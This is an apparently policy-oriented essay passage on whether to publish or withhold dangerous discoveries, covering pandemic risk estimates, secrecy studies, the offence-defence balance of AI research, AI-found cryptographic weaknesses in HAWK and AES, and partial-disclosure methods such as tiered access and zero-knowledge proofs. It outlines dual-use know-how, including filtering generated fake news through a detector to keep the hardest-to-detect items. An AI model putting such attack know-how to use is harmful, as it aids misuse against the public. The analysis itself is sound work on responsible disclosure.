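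Faster science might also end the time of perils sooner. American funding for infectious-disease research grew sharply in response to AIDS, and about 5 percent of new academic papers after May 2020 were about covid-19. The specialists' answers imply that the yearly chance of a large engineered pandemic will fall from 0.41 percent between 2030 and 2050 to 0.13 percent in the second half of the century. If research causes this decline, slowing research would prolong the danger. Clancy gives this an even chance as well.

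Multiplying these odds gives a chance of about 6 percent that faster science adds to a high risk of extinction (25% × 50% × 50%). A 6 percent chance of a 1 in 4,375 risk is a risk of about 1 in 70,000. That risk would outweigh the benefits of a year of science for anyone who values the future at more than about 2,000 years of present well-being, unless faster science makes extinction less likely in the other cases. Clancy declines to settle the question with this kind of calculation because he distrusts models so far outside historical experience. He concludes that funders should usually pursue faster science and lower risk as separate goals.

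### From a pause to a withheld method

A year's pause in science takes away all the benefits of that year's research and postpones all of the danger. Withholding a method takes away only some of the benefits and postpones only some of the danger, because the company usually keeps using the method itself. Whether withholding is worthwhile depends on how the lost benefits compare with the postponed danger.

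Leaving extinction aside, Clancy's figures suggest a rough test. On the specialists' forecast, the break-even danger is 3.4 times the expected danger (0.1315 ÷ 0.0385), so withholding research is worthwhile only if the share of the danger it removes is at least 3.4 times the share of the benefit it loses. On the superforecasters' forecast, the ratio has to be at least about 63. The length of the delay has little effect on this test, because a shorter delay reduces both the benefit lost and the danger removed.

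This test assumes that the method contributes to useful and dangerous discoveries in the same proportion as science overall. The average figures therefore don't apply to a tool like AnomalyMatch, which adds no danger, or to one that predicts how to make a virus more contagious, which adds far more danger than average. They are most relevant to a general speed-up, though Clancy counts only biological dangers and it might bring others.

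### What secrecy has cost

The test also needs an estimate of the benefits lost to secrecy. Nobody has measured this for AI methods, but economists have studied several cases in which governments or companies restricted technical information and later released it.

Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, studied the largest of them. During the Second World War, the US patent office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret, about one in every 25 filed, including applications on radar, cryptography and synthetic materials. An order suspended the patent and forbade the inventor to disclose the invention. Inventors who disobeyed faced up to two years in prison. In November 1945 the office lifted nearly all the orders at once, so an invention from 1940 could have been secret for five years and one from 1945 for only a few months.

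Gross used this difference because simply comparing secret patents with others would mislead, as officials had chosen the more important inventions for secrecy. He compared secret patents with others of the same type and year, and checked whether the gap changed with the length of secrecy. Among companies without war research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to be cited by later patents than those filed in 1940. Most of the difference came from citing patents filed three or four years afterwards, and it then faded. He calls the missing work a lost generation, although other inventors did build on the secret inventions years later.

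Small companies that received many secrecy orders were also more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, an effect that lasted until at least 1960. At the chemical company Du Pont, almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents appeared in the product catalogues of 1944 and 1946, compared with about a tenth of the terms from ordinary patents. The orders did keep the technology hidden, though, since new technical words from secret patents became much more common in books and other patents only from 1945, when the orders ended.

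Gross's figures may be too high for AI methods in one respect. The orders took away patent rights and often sales as well as publication, whereas a company that chooses to withhold a method can still sell what it produces. Companies with war research contracts could ask permission to share secret inventions with suppliers, and Gross found no detectable loss of later citations for them. Controlled sharing may have prevented some of the damage, but these companies also had the government as a customer, and his data cannot separate the two explanations.

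Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, examined a milder restriction. The company Celera raced the public Human Genome Project to sequence the human genome and published its draft in 2001. Anyone could look at the data, but companies had to pay substantial fees and negotiate a licence for any product based on them. The restriction affected 1,682 genes, about 6 percent of the total, and ended for each gene when the public project sequenced it again. The project had resequenced all of them by 2003.

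By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each of Celera's genes, compared with 2.1 on each of the other genes sequenced in the same year. Laboratories used 3 percent of Celera's genes in diagnostic tests, and 5.4 percent of the others. Celera's genes might have been less interesting, so Williams also checked whether research on a gene increased once its restriction ended, and whether genes that Celera held for longer fared worse. She concluded that the restriction reduced later research and products by 20 to 30 percent.

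Celera's terms resemble those of an AI company that lets people use a model under contract. The comparison suggests that even partial, temporary restrictions can leave a lasting gap. Outsiders could at least read Celera's data, though, whereas a company that withholds a method may give them nothing to study. Williams also notes that Celera may have made the whole genome available sooner by entering the race, and it may have entered because it hoped to sell its data. A rule forcing AI companies to publish everything could similarly discourage some of the work.

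Patents give their owners a monopoly in exchange for disclosure, so the effect of disclosure alone is hard to isolate. *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation* (Furman, Nagler and Watzinger, 2021) isolates it by studying a network of libraries holding copies of patents, which the US patent office expanded from 1975. Until 1997, these libraries were the only places outside the office's Washington headquarters where the public could consult patents, according to the researchers' brief for the Cato Institute. A new library gave local inventors more information without changing anyone's patent rights.

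In a 2018 working paper, Furman, Nagler and Watzinger reported that after a patent library opened, local patenting rose by 8 to 20 percent compared with similar regions, as inventors took up more ideas from elsewhere. This boost disappeared once the Internet arrived. A local library would do little for AI researchers, who already get papers online, but if a company withholds a method, researchers everywhere lose the chance to read about it. The loss would be smaller than the library figures suggest if people could learn the method in other ways, such as by hiring someone who knows it.

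None of these studies measures what share of a method's total benefit withholding destroys. If, for illustration, the share is a quarter, in the middle of Williams's range, withholding would have to remove about 85 percent of the method's danger to be worthwhile on the specialists' forecast (0.25 × 3.4). On the superforecasters' forecast, it would not be worthwhile even if it removed all of the danger. Only the risk of extinction, or a method unusually well suited to causing harm, could change that conclusion.

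### Speeding up protective work first

If slowing everything down sacrifices so many benefits, it may be better to change the order in which technologies arrive. *Differential Technology Development* (Sandbrink et al., 2022) recommends delaying technologies that increase risk and bringing forward those that reduce it. Technologies that reduce risk include defences, such as vaccines; safety features that make a risky technology less dangerous; and substitutes that do the same job at lower risk, such as low-emission energy in place of fossil fuels.

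Before releasing a new discovery method, a laboratory could use it to develop vaccines, treatments and better screening of DNA orders. The laboratory would lose fewer of the method's benefits than if it left the method unused, and defenders would have a head start.

In Clancy's model, there is a 2 percent chance each year that the present era ends, so the time of perils lasts about 50 years on average. Starting it a year earlier adds about a fiftieth to humanity's total exposure. To cancel the added risk of extinction, the extra research would have to make every year of the period about 2 percent safer. Clancy guesses that an ordinary year of science would make each year only about 0.26 percent safer. Speeding up the usual mix of research would therefore fall well short, and a much larger share would have to go into protection.

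Critics doubt that anyone can tell in advance which work is protective. Clancy quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs." He expected any division into useful and harmful subjects to break down within about a decade. A reviewer would reasonably have called MegaSyn's penalty for toxicity a safety feature, for example, before Urbina's team reversed it.

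Clancy replies that a few years could still be valuable if AI is about to change the world, perhaps by supplying defences that do not yet exist. The sorting doesn't have to be perfect either, because funders can back clearly protective work without classifying the rest of science. Better masks and air filters offer an attacker very little, and a faster way to manufacture vaccines protects many more people than it endangers.

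Von Neumann's objection is much stronger for a method that improves reasoning or experimental design in every field, because its inventors can't release it for protective uses only. They can choose which problems to work on first, but once they publish the method, others can apply it to whatever problems they like.

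## When a publication helps attackers more than defenders

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a way to judge whether to publish a particular paper, which Clancy's averages for all of science cannot settle. It takes the idea of an offence-defence balance from the study of war, where it means how easy it is to attack compared with defending. For a piece of knowledge, it means how much publication would help people who want to misuse a technology compared with people who want to stop them.

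Shevlane and Dafoe, then at Oxford, were responding to a dispute over OpenAI's language model GPT-2. When OpenAI announced the model in February 2019, it withheld the larger versions because people might use them to mass-produce fake reviews and fake news. It called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", after the computer security custom of warning a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Critics also drew on computer security, arguing that malicious people would build such models anyway and that defenders needed to study them. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt and published a version of GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI researchers were applying conclusions from computer security without checking whether AI research resembles software flaws closely enough.

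### What attackers gain

Publication makes little difference to attackers who could discover the knowledge themselves or get it from each other. Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers disregard a separate argument they often make, that another group will soon publish the same result. If several groups each used this excuse, a result that all of them considered dangerous would still come out. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

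An attacker also has to be able to use the knowledge. Some people who want to do harm never read research, or can't follow it. Some papers contain everything an attack requires, but others are useless without a laboratory and years of practice. Even defensive knowledge can help attackers. Grover is a program that writes fake news so that researchers can learn to detect it. Its developers ran its articles through their own detector and discarded the ones the detector caught, which left articles that were harder to detect. Anyone with a copy of the detector could do the same to pick out the most convincing fakes.

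Publication most helps people who can apply a finding but could not have made it themselves, like Aum Shinrikyo's virologist. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the Goldilocks zone. It includes even very capable attackers when only a handful of scientists could have had the insight, and beginners when the publication includes code they can run. A new idea is most useful to skilled attackers who could not quite have reached it alone. Code is most useful to less skilled attackers, since an expert could write it from the paper. A trained model helps people who can't afford to train their own.

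### What defenders gain

Defenders, too, may already have the knowledge or be unable to use it. A warning helps them little if the technology has only one obvious misuse, but a great deal if the paper reveals one hidden weakness among many. Shevlane and Dafoe then ask how many more people would work on a solution after publication, whether an effective solution is possible, and how easily it could reach everyone who needs it.

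Publication can help attackers more than defenders when a danger has no good remedy, or when the remedy is hard to apply. There is still no vaccine against HIV, so a paper on how to make a similar virus would do little for defenders. A blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bomb shelter. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key. To protect themselves, owners all over the world would have had to replace their locks by hand. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, though publishing such findings was customary in his own field.

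The greater the potential harm, the more these answers matter, whether they favor publishing or withholding. But Shevlane and Dafoe consider only security, not the medical, economic and scientific benefits of publishing, so a paper that helps attackers more than defenders may still be worth publishing.

### Why the habits of software security do not carry over

People who find software flaws usually publish them after giving the maker time to repair them. Shevlane and Dafoe considered this reasonable for software as it was in 2020, because publication led to repairs. Programmers could often write a patch within weeks, the patch removed the flaw completely, and many users received it automatically. Secrecy achieved little because attackers had a fair chance of finding a flaw themselves, since flaws are easier to find than scientific discoveries are to make.

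Misuse of AI often exploits ordinary human habits, which nobody can patch. Criminals once used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They succeeded because people trust a familiar voice, which is nearly always a useful habit. A program might be able to recognise fake voices, but using it widely could mean monitoring calls and interrupting genuine ones with false alarms. Some defenders are large technology companies whose many AI researchers could have found the idea without the paper.

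Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in "a significant fraction of cases", and more often than publishing software flaws does. They rely on examples and did not count cases, so the size of that fraction is their judgement. Their examples are also about AI that imitates people. When an AI system makes discoveries, whether publication helps attackers more than defenders depends on what the system finds. Programmers can patch a software flaw, but there may be no remedy for a way to make a biological virus spread more easily.

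### The HAWK and AES results

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* announced two findings by Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company offers only to selected organisations. One concerned HAWK, a digital signature scheme that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was considering as a standard that would remain secure against quantum computers. In a digital signature scheme, the owner of a secret key signs messages and anyone can check the signatures, but someone who recovers the key can forge them.

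HAWK relies on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. To recover the key, an attacker has to find a hidden transformation between two lattices. Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had already shown that an extra symmetry would reduce this to a search in a lattice with roughly half as many dimensions, according to The Hacker News' *Claude AI Just Cracked a Post-Quantum Test Scheme* (2026). HAWK had survived two years of expert review, and nobody had found a symmetry that worked against it until Mythos Preview did. The whole attack took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

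For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the new attack cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ operations (about 18 billion billion) to 2³⁸ (about 275 billion), a reduction by a factor of about 67 million. Anthropic's program takes about three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores. At the same pace, 2⁶⁴ operations would take about 28,000 years.

HAWK-256 exists only as a target for codebreakers. For the two versions meant for real use, the estimated work needed for an attack fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ and from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸², and The Hacker News notes that both remain impractical to attack. Doubling the size of HAWK's keys would restore its strength but remove many of its advantages over other schemes. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published the full paper on 28 July, with code that works only on HAWK-256. HAWK's developer then announced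 its withdrawal from NIST's process, according to Samaa TV's *Anthropic AI helps uncover fatal flaw in quantum-resistant HAWK algorithm*.

The other finding concerned AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and cryptographers attack versions with fewer rounds to estimate how secure the full cipher is. Mythos Preview sped up the best attack of its type on the seven-round version by a factor of 200 to 800, mainly by removing a step in which the attacker had to try 256 possibilities. The attacker would still have to get the defender to encrypt about 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choice, a 4 followed by 31 zeros, which is impossible in practice. Mythos Preview took a week to find the improvement, and two Anthropic researchers then spent nearly a month checking that it was correct.

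### A flaw that nobody can fix

Neither result required changes to any production system. Anthropic points out that many ciphers in use have received less scrutiny than they deserve, and says researchers should consider what to do if a model breaks one. It proposes no rule, but says academia, government and industry should help work one out.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model breaks the cipher protecting the radio link of 400,000 pacemakers. An attacker standing nearby could change a patient's heartbeat. The cipher is part of the chip, so the manufacturer can't update it, and doctors can't switch off the radio without removing the device. Shevlane and Dafoe's questions give very different answers for this finding and for HAWK:

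| | HAWK attack | Pacemaker attack |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers have it anyway? | Possibly, since a public paper pointed the way | Only if they chose to study this cipher among many |
| Could they use it? | No, because nobody had deployed HAWK | Yes, with the code and a radio |
| Would defenders have it anyway? | Perhaps not, since two years of expert review had missed it | Probably not |
| Does a fix exist? | Abandon the scheme or double its keys | Only surgery |
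| How would the fix spread? | Nobody has to change a working system | One operation at a time, over years |

Publishing the attack on HAWK clearly helped defenders more than attackers. Withholding it would have been more dangerous, because NIST might have adopted the scheme and attackers might have found the weakness once millions of people relied on it. The wait from June to late July also did little harm, since no user was at risk.

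Publishing the full pacemaker attack would help attackers immediately, but it would take much longer to help patients. The manufacturer needs the details to design a safer chip, but it can receive them privately. Doctors and regulators need to know that the devices are unsafe, but they can learn this without the code. Most patients could do little with a public warning except worry or have an operation that carries its own risk. Shevlane and Dafoe make a similar point about telling users to "decide for themselves" when they have no good options.

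Secrecy would still leave patients exposed if someone else found the weakness, and the manufacturer might keep selling the old chip if nobody outside knew about the problem. These are good reasons to set a date for reviewing the decision and to tell a regulator as well as the manufacturer, but much weaker reasons to publish a working attack while nearly all the devices are still in use.

The AES result is harder to classify than the HAWK result because almost everyone depends on AES. Nobody can use the seven-round attack, so the paper is harmless on its own. But cryptographers do such work partly to find techniques that might later extend to the full cipher. They have published attacks on reduced versions for decades because they want to learn of a weakness while there is still time to replace the cipher. That reasoning holds as long as attacks improve slowly enough for people to respond.

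### When discovery outruns repair

Software flaws are supposed to be the easy case for publication, because programmers can fix them. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder tells the software's maintainers privately, gives them time to release a fix, and then publishes. Anthropic (2026) follows this practice for flaws its models find in open-source software, and reports the totals on a public dashboard. By 2 November 2026, it had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities to the maintainers of 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of these vulnerabilities, or about one in eight. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) still gave the same totals on 30 November.

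*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, reproduces the totals for 22 May, when 1,596 vulnerabilities had been disclosed and 97 patched. In just over five months after that, the share with a known patch doubled from 6 to 12 percent, but the number without one tripled from 1,499 to 4,458. Anthropic was sending maintainers about 150 reports a week, and they were patching about 23.

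Some of the 4,458 need no repair. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without review by an outside security firm, and warns that these may include false positives. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, had published 34 reports from Anthropic by early November. He had rejected 19 because they did not describe vulnerabilities and confirmed six, all of low severity, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Other reports arrived too recently for anyone to have fixed the flaws by 2 November.

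VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, gives a much lower figure of 217 fixes. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), the 217 are the fixes marked as such in Anthropic's ledger of individual findings. The 629 also include patches that maintainers released without replying to Anthropic. The ledger also contains many duplicates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as findings that repeat another of Anthropic's own findings. They therefore don't support VulnCheck's inference that other people are finding and fixing the same flaws first.

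A patch doesn't protect users until they install it. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) described a serious Linux flaw that an attacker could exploit over the internet without logging in. Linux developers fixed it in mid-October, but two widely used versions, Ubuntu and Red Hat, were still vulnerable on 31 October. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins counted about 2.1 million servers that accepted the type of connection involved, and had already seen someone apparently scanning for them.

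Most of what the models find has not reached any maintainer. They had produced 37,966 candidate flaws by November, and outside firms had reviewed 6,376. Anthropic says human review is the slowest step, and that it has not yet reported many confirmed flaws because it lacks the capacity. In 2020 Shevlane and Dafoe could assume that software flaws would normally be fixed quickly and completely. When models find flaws faster than people can check and fix them, a fixable flaw may go unfixed for months.

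### What this does to fixed deadlines

Publication deadlines are meant to stop software makers from ignoring a flaw indefinitely. Google's Project Zero, which searches for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, used to allow 90 days for a fix and another 30 for users to install it. In November, Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that the team would publish on day 90 whether or not a fix existed. The limit will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the company's limit from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, for flaws it reports from January 2027.

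Both organisations argue that attackers are increasingly likely to find the same flaw anyway, so secrecy protects users for less time. Silvanovich adds that attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. The old 30-day wait after a patch could therefore give users a false sense of security.

The dashboard figures are a reason for caution, because publishing an unrepaired flaw gives it to attackers who would not otherwise have found it. AI has made secrecy less useful and publication more dangerous. Shorter deadlines will help if they speed up repairs. A large company can hire more engineers to meet a deadline, but a volunteer who maintains a program in the evenings can't. Hutchins warned that maintainers would "burn out and give up", according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*.

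The companies that receive most of Project Zero's reports also objected that they might fix the flaws it reported before worse ones that had no deadline, and that a company that couldn't meet a deadline might stop trying. Silvanovich says the team is shortening its deadline gradually for these reasons. Anthropic includes a suggested patch with its reports when it can, and agrees on a pace with maintainers before sending many reports to one project.

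Project Zero sets the same deadline whatever a flaw's severity, because severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find it. Anthropic gives less time for more serious flaws. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, severity raises the stakes without changing which side publication helps. A shorter deadline for the worst flaws is therefore a good idea only if maintainers can meet it, because otherwise the most dangerous flaws become public first, before they are fixed.

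Both policies allow exceptions. Anthropic will agree on a different schedule for software that is hard to update, such as in critical infrastructure. Project Zero has granted five exceptions in 12 years, according to its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, including for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown. The hypothetical pacemaker flaw would qualify under either policy. If models find many such flaws, exceptions will become common, and someone will have to decide whether to grant each one.

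In practice, some flaws already become public later than planned and others earlier. Anthropic left some serious flaws unpublished after its 90-day limit and is giving the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days. A later issue of Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reported that a flaw in the programming language Java leaked in November, before the firm that found it had planned to publish. A month earlier, the same firm had lost control of the disclosure of a flaw in the language PHP. Since 26 October, Curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public because it receives so many, KIberblick reports.

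### Methods whose uses nobody can list

Each publication discussed so far concerned one known weakness, but a general method may find thousands that nobody yet knows about. In October 2026, according to Hackaday, OpenAI used an unreleased model to search the core of Linux automatically and produced 948 working attacks for about $1.2 million. OpenAI can report those flaws to Linux developers one at a time, but a paper explaining how to build the search would help people look for flaws in any other program, including those nobody maintains.

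Some of Shevlane and Dafoe's questions can still be answered for a general method. A group can estimate whether others would soon invent it, and whether they would have the money and skill to use it. Anthropic's AES work needed little beyond the model itself. Early runs ended with Claude concluding that no improvement was possible, and a researcher replied with a few short messages urging it to look for new ideas. Anthropic published those messages along with a record of Claude's reasoning, but the messages would be of little use to someone without a comparable model.

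The questions about fixes can't be answered in the same way, because each discovery would need a different fix. Suppose a published method leads to 100 discoveries, of which defenders can deal with 95. If each of those 95 prevents one unit of harm and each of the other five causes 15, publication prevents 20 units overall. If each of the five causes 20, publication adds five units of harm overall. To tell which case applies, the group would need to know, before anyone makes these discoveries, how many will have no remedy and how harmful those will be.

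Shevlane and Dafoe partly anticipated this difficulty. They advise researchers to assess all the models and methods that a paper may lead to, because a weakness that makes one model harmless may soon disappear. Some people thought GPT-2 would be useless for propaganda because its text was hard to steer, but later models were becoming easier to steer. The advice works when those models and methods have a fairly clear purpose, such as imitating voices. But a method that speeds up research in every field can lead to vaccines and pathogens, and to software patches and attacks, so their framework doesn't show whether publishing it would help attackers more than defenders overall.

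A group could still test its method before publishing by trying it on a range of targets and counting how often it finds something dangerous that nobody can fix. Anthropic's follow-up work on other ciphers is a small example, although the company did it to explore the model's abilities. Mythos Preview's attack could recover the key of a 13-round version of LEA, a cipher for small devices, in under an hour on a desktop computer, but the full cipher has 24 rounds. The model also broke six of the 32 rounds of another cipher, Serpent. None of the attacks Anthropic described broke a full cipher in use.

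Such a test can cover only the targets the group thinks to include, and a group of cryptographers would probably not include viruses. Its results would also go out of date. Anthropic says that within a year, language models went from failing against the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that expert reviewers had missed. A method that finds nothing dangerous with one model may find something dangerous with the next, after the paper is public.

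## Ways to publish part of a discovery

When a group can't rule out serious harm from its work, it can publish some parts and withhold others, as several groups have done since 2025. They have reserved sensitive details for approved scientists, proved a claim without explaining it, published results while withholding the tool that found them, or trained a model without dangerous data. These methods differ in what outsiders can still check and in how easily someone can bypass them.

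### Details for approved scientists

In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biology at the University of Washington. With his colleague Bruce Wittmann and the biochemist David Baker, he found that the software DNA companies use to screen orders could miss AI-redesigned versions of a toxic protein. The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* reports that the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council came to the workshop with the paper in hand and told Horvitz, "You probably don't want to distribute this."

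Horvitz's team kept the work, known as the Paraphrase Project, confidential for about two years. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains that the team modelled its approach on the private disclosure of software flaws. For 10 months it worked privately with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and other partners to find and fix weaknesses in the screening. It published only after companies had widely adopted the improvements. According to The Tech, the new software caught almost all the potentially hazardous sequences. It is unknown how many of the proteins would have been toxic, because nobody made them.

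The delay dealt with the most urgent danger, but the paper's methods could still help someone look for new gaps. So the team spent weeks consulting government agencies and biosecurity experts about what to publish. Some wanted full openness so that other scientists could reproduce the study and build on it, while others wanted the team to hold back.

*Science* rejected the first version of the paper because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the work. This didn't surprise Horvitz, who wanted to prevent attackers from reproducing it. Rewording the paper could not satisfy both the journal's usual standard and the team's safety policy.

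The team let different readers see different amounts. *Science* published the paper in October 2025, and the sensitive data and code went to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit. The material is in several tiers, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the most hazardous software. Scientists who want access tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they intend to do. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement not to pass the material on.

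Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storage and reviews permanently, and another trusted organisation will take over if IBBIS closes. IBBIS can declassify material once the risk has fallen. Microsoft believes the journal is the first leading scientific journal to formally endorse tiered access as a way to manage an information hazard.

Anyone can now read the main findings, but only approved scientists can repeat the study in detail. This is still considerably better than asking readers to trust the authors. When Urbina's team described its MegaSyn experiment, the journal's reviewers could see the withheld procedure. IBBIS gives similar access to scientists who want to check or continue the work years later, and Microsoft doesn't decide who gets it.

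The committee can confirm an applicant's identity and employer much more easily than their intentions, and even the applicant may not know what the work is for, as happened at Biopreparat. If an approved person leaks the data, IBBIS may be able to sue them under the agreement, but it can't make the data secret again.

Strict checks can also exclude honest scientists, especially those at institutions the committee doesn't know. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, published *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*. The framework recommends stricter access for riskier tools but gives equal weight to fair access. These two aims conflict most often for scientists in poorer countries, who may have a good reason to study a dangerous pathogen but few well-known colleagues to vouch for them.

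The Paraphrase Project also had two advantages that other research may lack. DNA companies could improve their screening, and Horvitz's team knew which companies to approach. The inventor of a general method would not know whom to approach.

### How Google proved a claim without explaining it

The public has to trust the scientists whom IBBIS approves. A zero-knowledge proof can remove the need for that trust for some claims, because anyone can check the proof without seeing the secret behind it. For example, someone could run a program that adds two secret numbers and then publish a proof that the answer was 5. Readers could confirm the answer but couldn't tell whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

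Google's quantum computing group used this kind of proof in March 2026 for research on codebreaking. The research did not involve AI, but it is the clearest test so far of whether a laboratory can announce a discovery while hiding how it works.

Bitcoin, most other cryptocurrencies and much of the internet rely on elliptic-curve cryptography. It uses a curve on which any two points can be added to give a third. To make a public key, a computer adds a fixed starting point to itself a secret number of times. This is quick, but no ordinary computer can work back from the public key to the secret number in any useful time. A large enough quantum computer, which nobody has built yet, could do so with Shor's algorithm.

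In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) announced that a quantum attack on elliptic curve cryptography would need far fewer computing resources than people had thought. They had designed two circuits (sequences of operations for a quantum computer) for the attack. One needs at most 1,200 logical qubits, which are error-corrected units of quantum memory, and 90 million Toffoli gates, the operations that largely determine how long the attack takes. The other needs 1,450 logical qubits but only 70 million Toffoli gates.

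On the kind of hardware Google builds, either circuit would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, about a twentieth of the previous estimate. A machine that had done part of the calculation in advance could find a secret key about nine minutes after receiving the matching public key. Bitcoin takes ten minutes on average to record a transaction, so a thief might be able to intercept a payment before it is recorded.

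Babbush and colleagues wanted the owners of cryptocurrencies to know this, because people who overestimate the resources an attack requires may put off replacing their cryptography. But they thought the circuits themselves could help an attacker. They compared the problem to hardware flaws and other weaknesses that are hard to repair, which security researchers often wait to publish until well after the usual few months. New cryptography already exists, but moving to it will take years, and some coins may never move. Up to 2.3 million bitcoins are vulnerable and dormant, in some cases because the owners have lost their keys.

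Publishing the cost without any evidence would have caused a different problem. The value of a cryptocurrency depends on public confidence, so an unsupported claim that someone can break it may do damage even if it is false. Google therefore needed to convince sceptical strangers without showing them the circuits. It did this in four steps:

1. The team published a digital fingerprint of each circuit, which committed it to that circuit without revealing the contents.
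2. A program used the circuit's own contents to generate 9,024 test inputs, so the team could not simply choose inputs that a faulty circuit happened to get right.
3. The program simulated the circuit on every input, checked the answers, and counted the qubits and gates.
4. A software tool called SP1 produced a short proof that the program had run correctly to the end. Anyone can check this proof without the circuit.

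The tests covered only the addition of two points, which uses most of the gates. The rest of the attack was already public. The full attack performs 28 additions, each of which needs another 3 × 2¹⁶ (196,608) gates to look up numbers in a table. For the circuit with fewer qubits, the proof guarantees at most 2.7 million gates per addition. The total is therefore at most 28 × (2,700,000 + 196,608), or about 81 million, which is within the 90 million that Google announced.

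The circuit could still give wrong answers on untested inputs, but Shor's algorithm works even if a small proportion of additions are wrong. If the circuit failed on more than 1 percent of inputs, its chance of passing every test would be at most 0.99⁹⁰²⁴, or about 1 in 10³⁹.

This method suits claims that a computer can test by itself. Someone who found the hypothetical attack on pacemakers could use it to convince a regulator, without handing over the code, that the attack works. A chemist could not use it to show that a catalyst works, because the evidence comes from a laboratory, and a proof about a computer program can't show that someone measured the catalyst honestly. Many claims about faster discovery also depend on laboratory experiments.

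### A forged proof

Two weeks after Google's announcement, the security company Trail of Bits published a proof that seemed to describe a far better circuit, with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates. Google's software accepted the proof as genuine. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* explains that the company had found mistakes in the program that tested the circuits and counted their operations, and had not improved the attack itself. The mistakes did not affect Google's scientific claims, and Google has since corrected the program.

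The forgery shows that readers of a zero-knowledge proof still have to trust the software that tested the hidden circuit. Experts can check the circuit in an ordinary paper for errors, but few specialists in quantum computing are trained to find mistakes in this kind of testing software. Trail of Bits found the mistakes only because Google had published the testing program with clear instructions. If Google had kept the program secret too, the proof would have looked just as convincing but been easier to forge.

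Babbush and colleagues point out that the proof also relies on elliptic curves, so a large quantum computer could eventually forge such a proof. This does no harm today, but a laboratory that wants its proof to remain convincing for decades would need to use a different kind of proof.

### How the circuits became public

On 1 June 2026, two months after the announcement, André Schrottenloher of the French research institute Inria published circuits about as good as Google's. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) reports that they use about 1.5 percent more qubits and 6.5 to 10 percent fewer Toffoli gates. He also published his code. He did not discuss Google's reasons for secrecy in detail, saying only that he was following earlier researchers who made their results fully reproducible.

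Craig Gidney, the Google researcher who had found the improvement, congratulated him the same day. *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026) explains why the circuits had been kept secret. Gidney had intended to publish them, as he had with similar work, but met resistance because a quantum computer able to use them might exist within years. He thought this unlikely, though he put the chance above 10 percent. The zero-knowledge proof was a compromise, and he and his colleagues did not expect the secret to last the year.

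They had already published the most important part of it. The step that uses the most resources in adding two points is a multiplication, and four months before the announcement they had described a more efficient way to multiply in a paper about a different quantum algorithm. Gidney knew that readers of the earlier paper could work out the rest, and Schrottenloher did. *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (2026) extends the technique and also traces it to a paper by Gidney, his colleague Tanuj Khattar and others.

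To protect the circuits properly, Google would have had to withhold the earlier paper too, even though it was on a different subject. Gidney compares secrets to lies because keeping one secret means having to keep another. This is a serious difficulty for any laboratory that wants to withhold one application of a general technique.

Gidney also gives three reasons to think the method would have failed anyway. First, announcing a secret attracts attention, and quantum computing is such a small field that publicity could multiply the number of people working on a problem by a hundred. Second, people are more likely to solve a problem once they know it has a solution. His example is George Dantzig, who as a student solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. Third, an announcement identifies the people who know the secret, so a criminal or a government knows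 whom to threaten. He concludes, "We should just publish openly."

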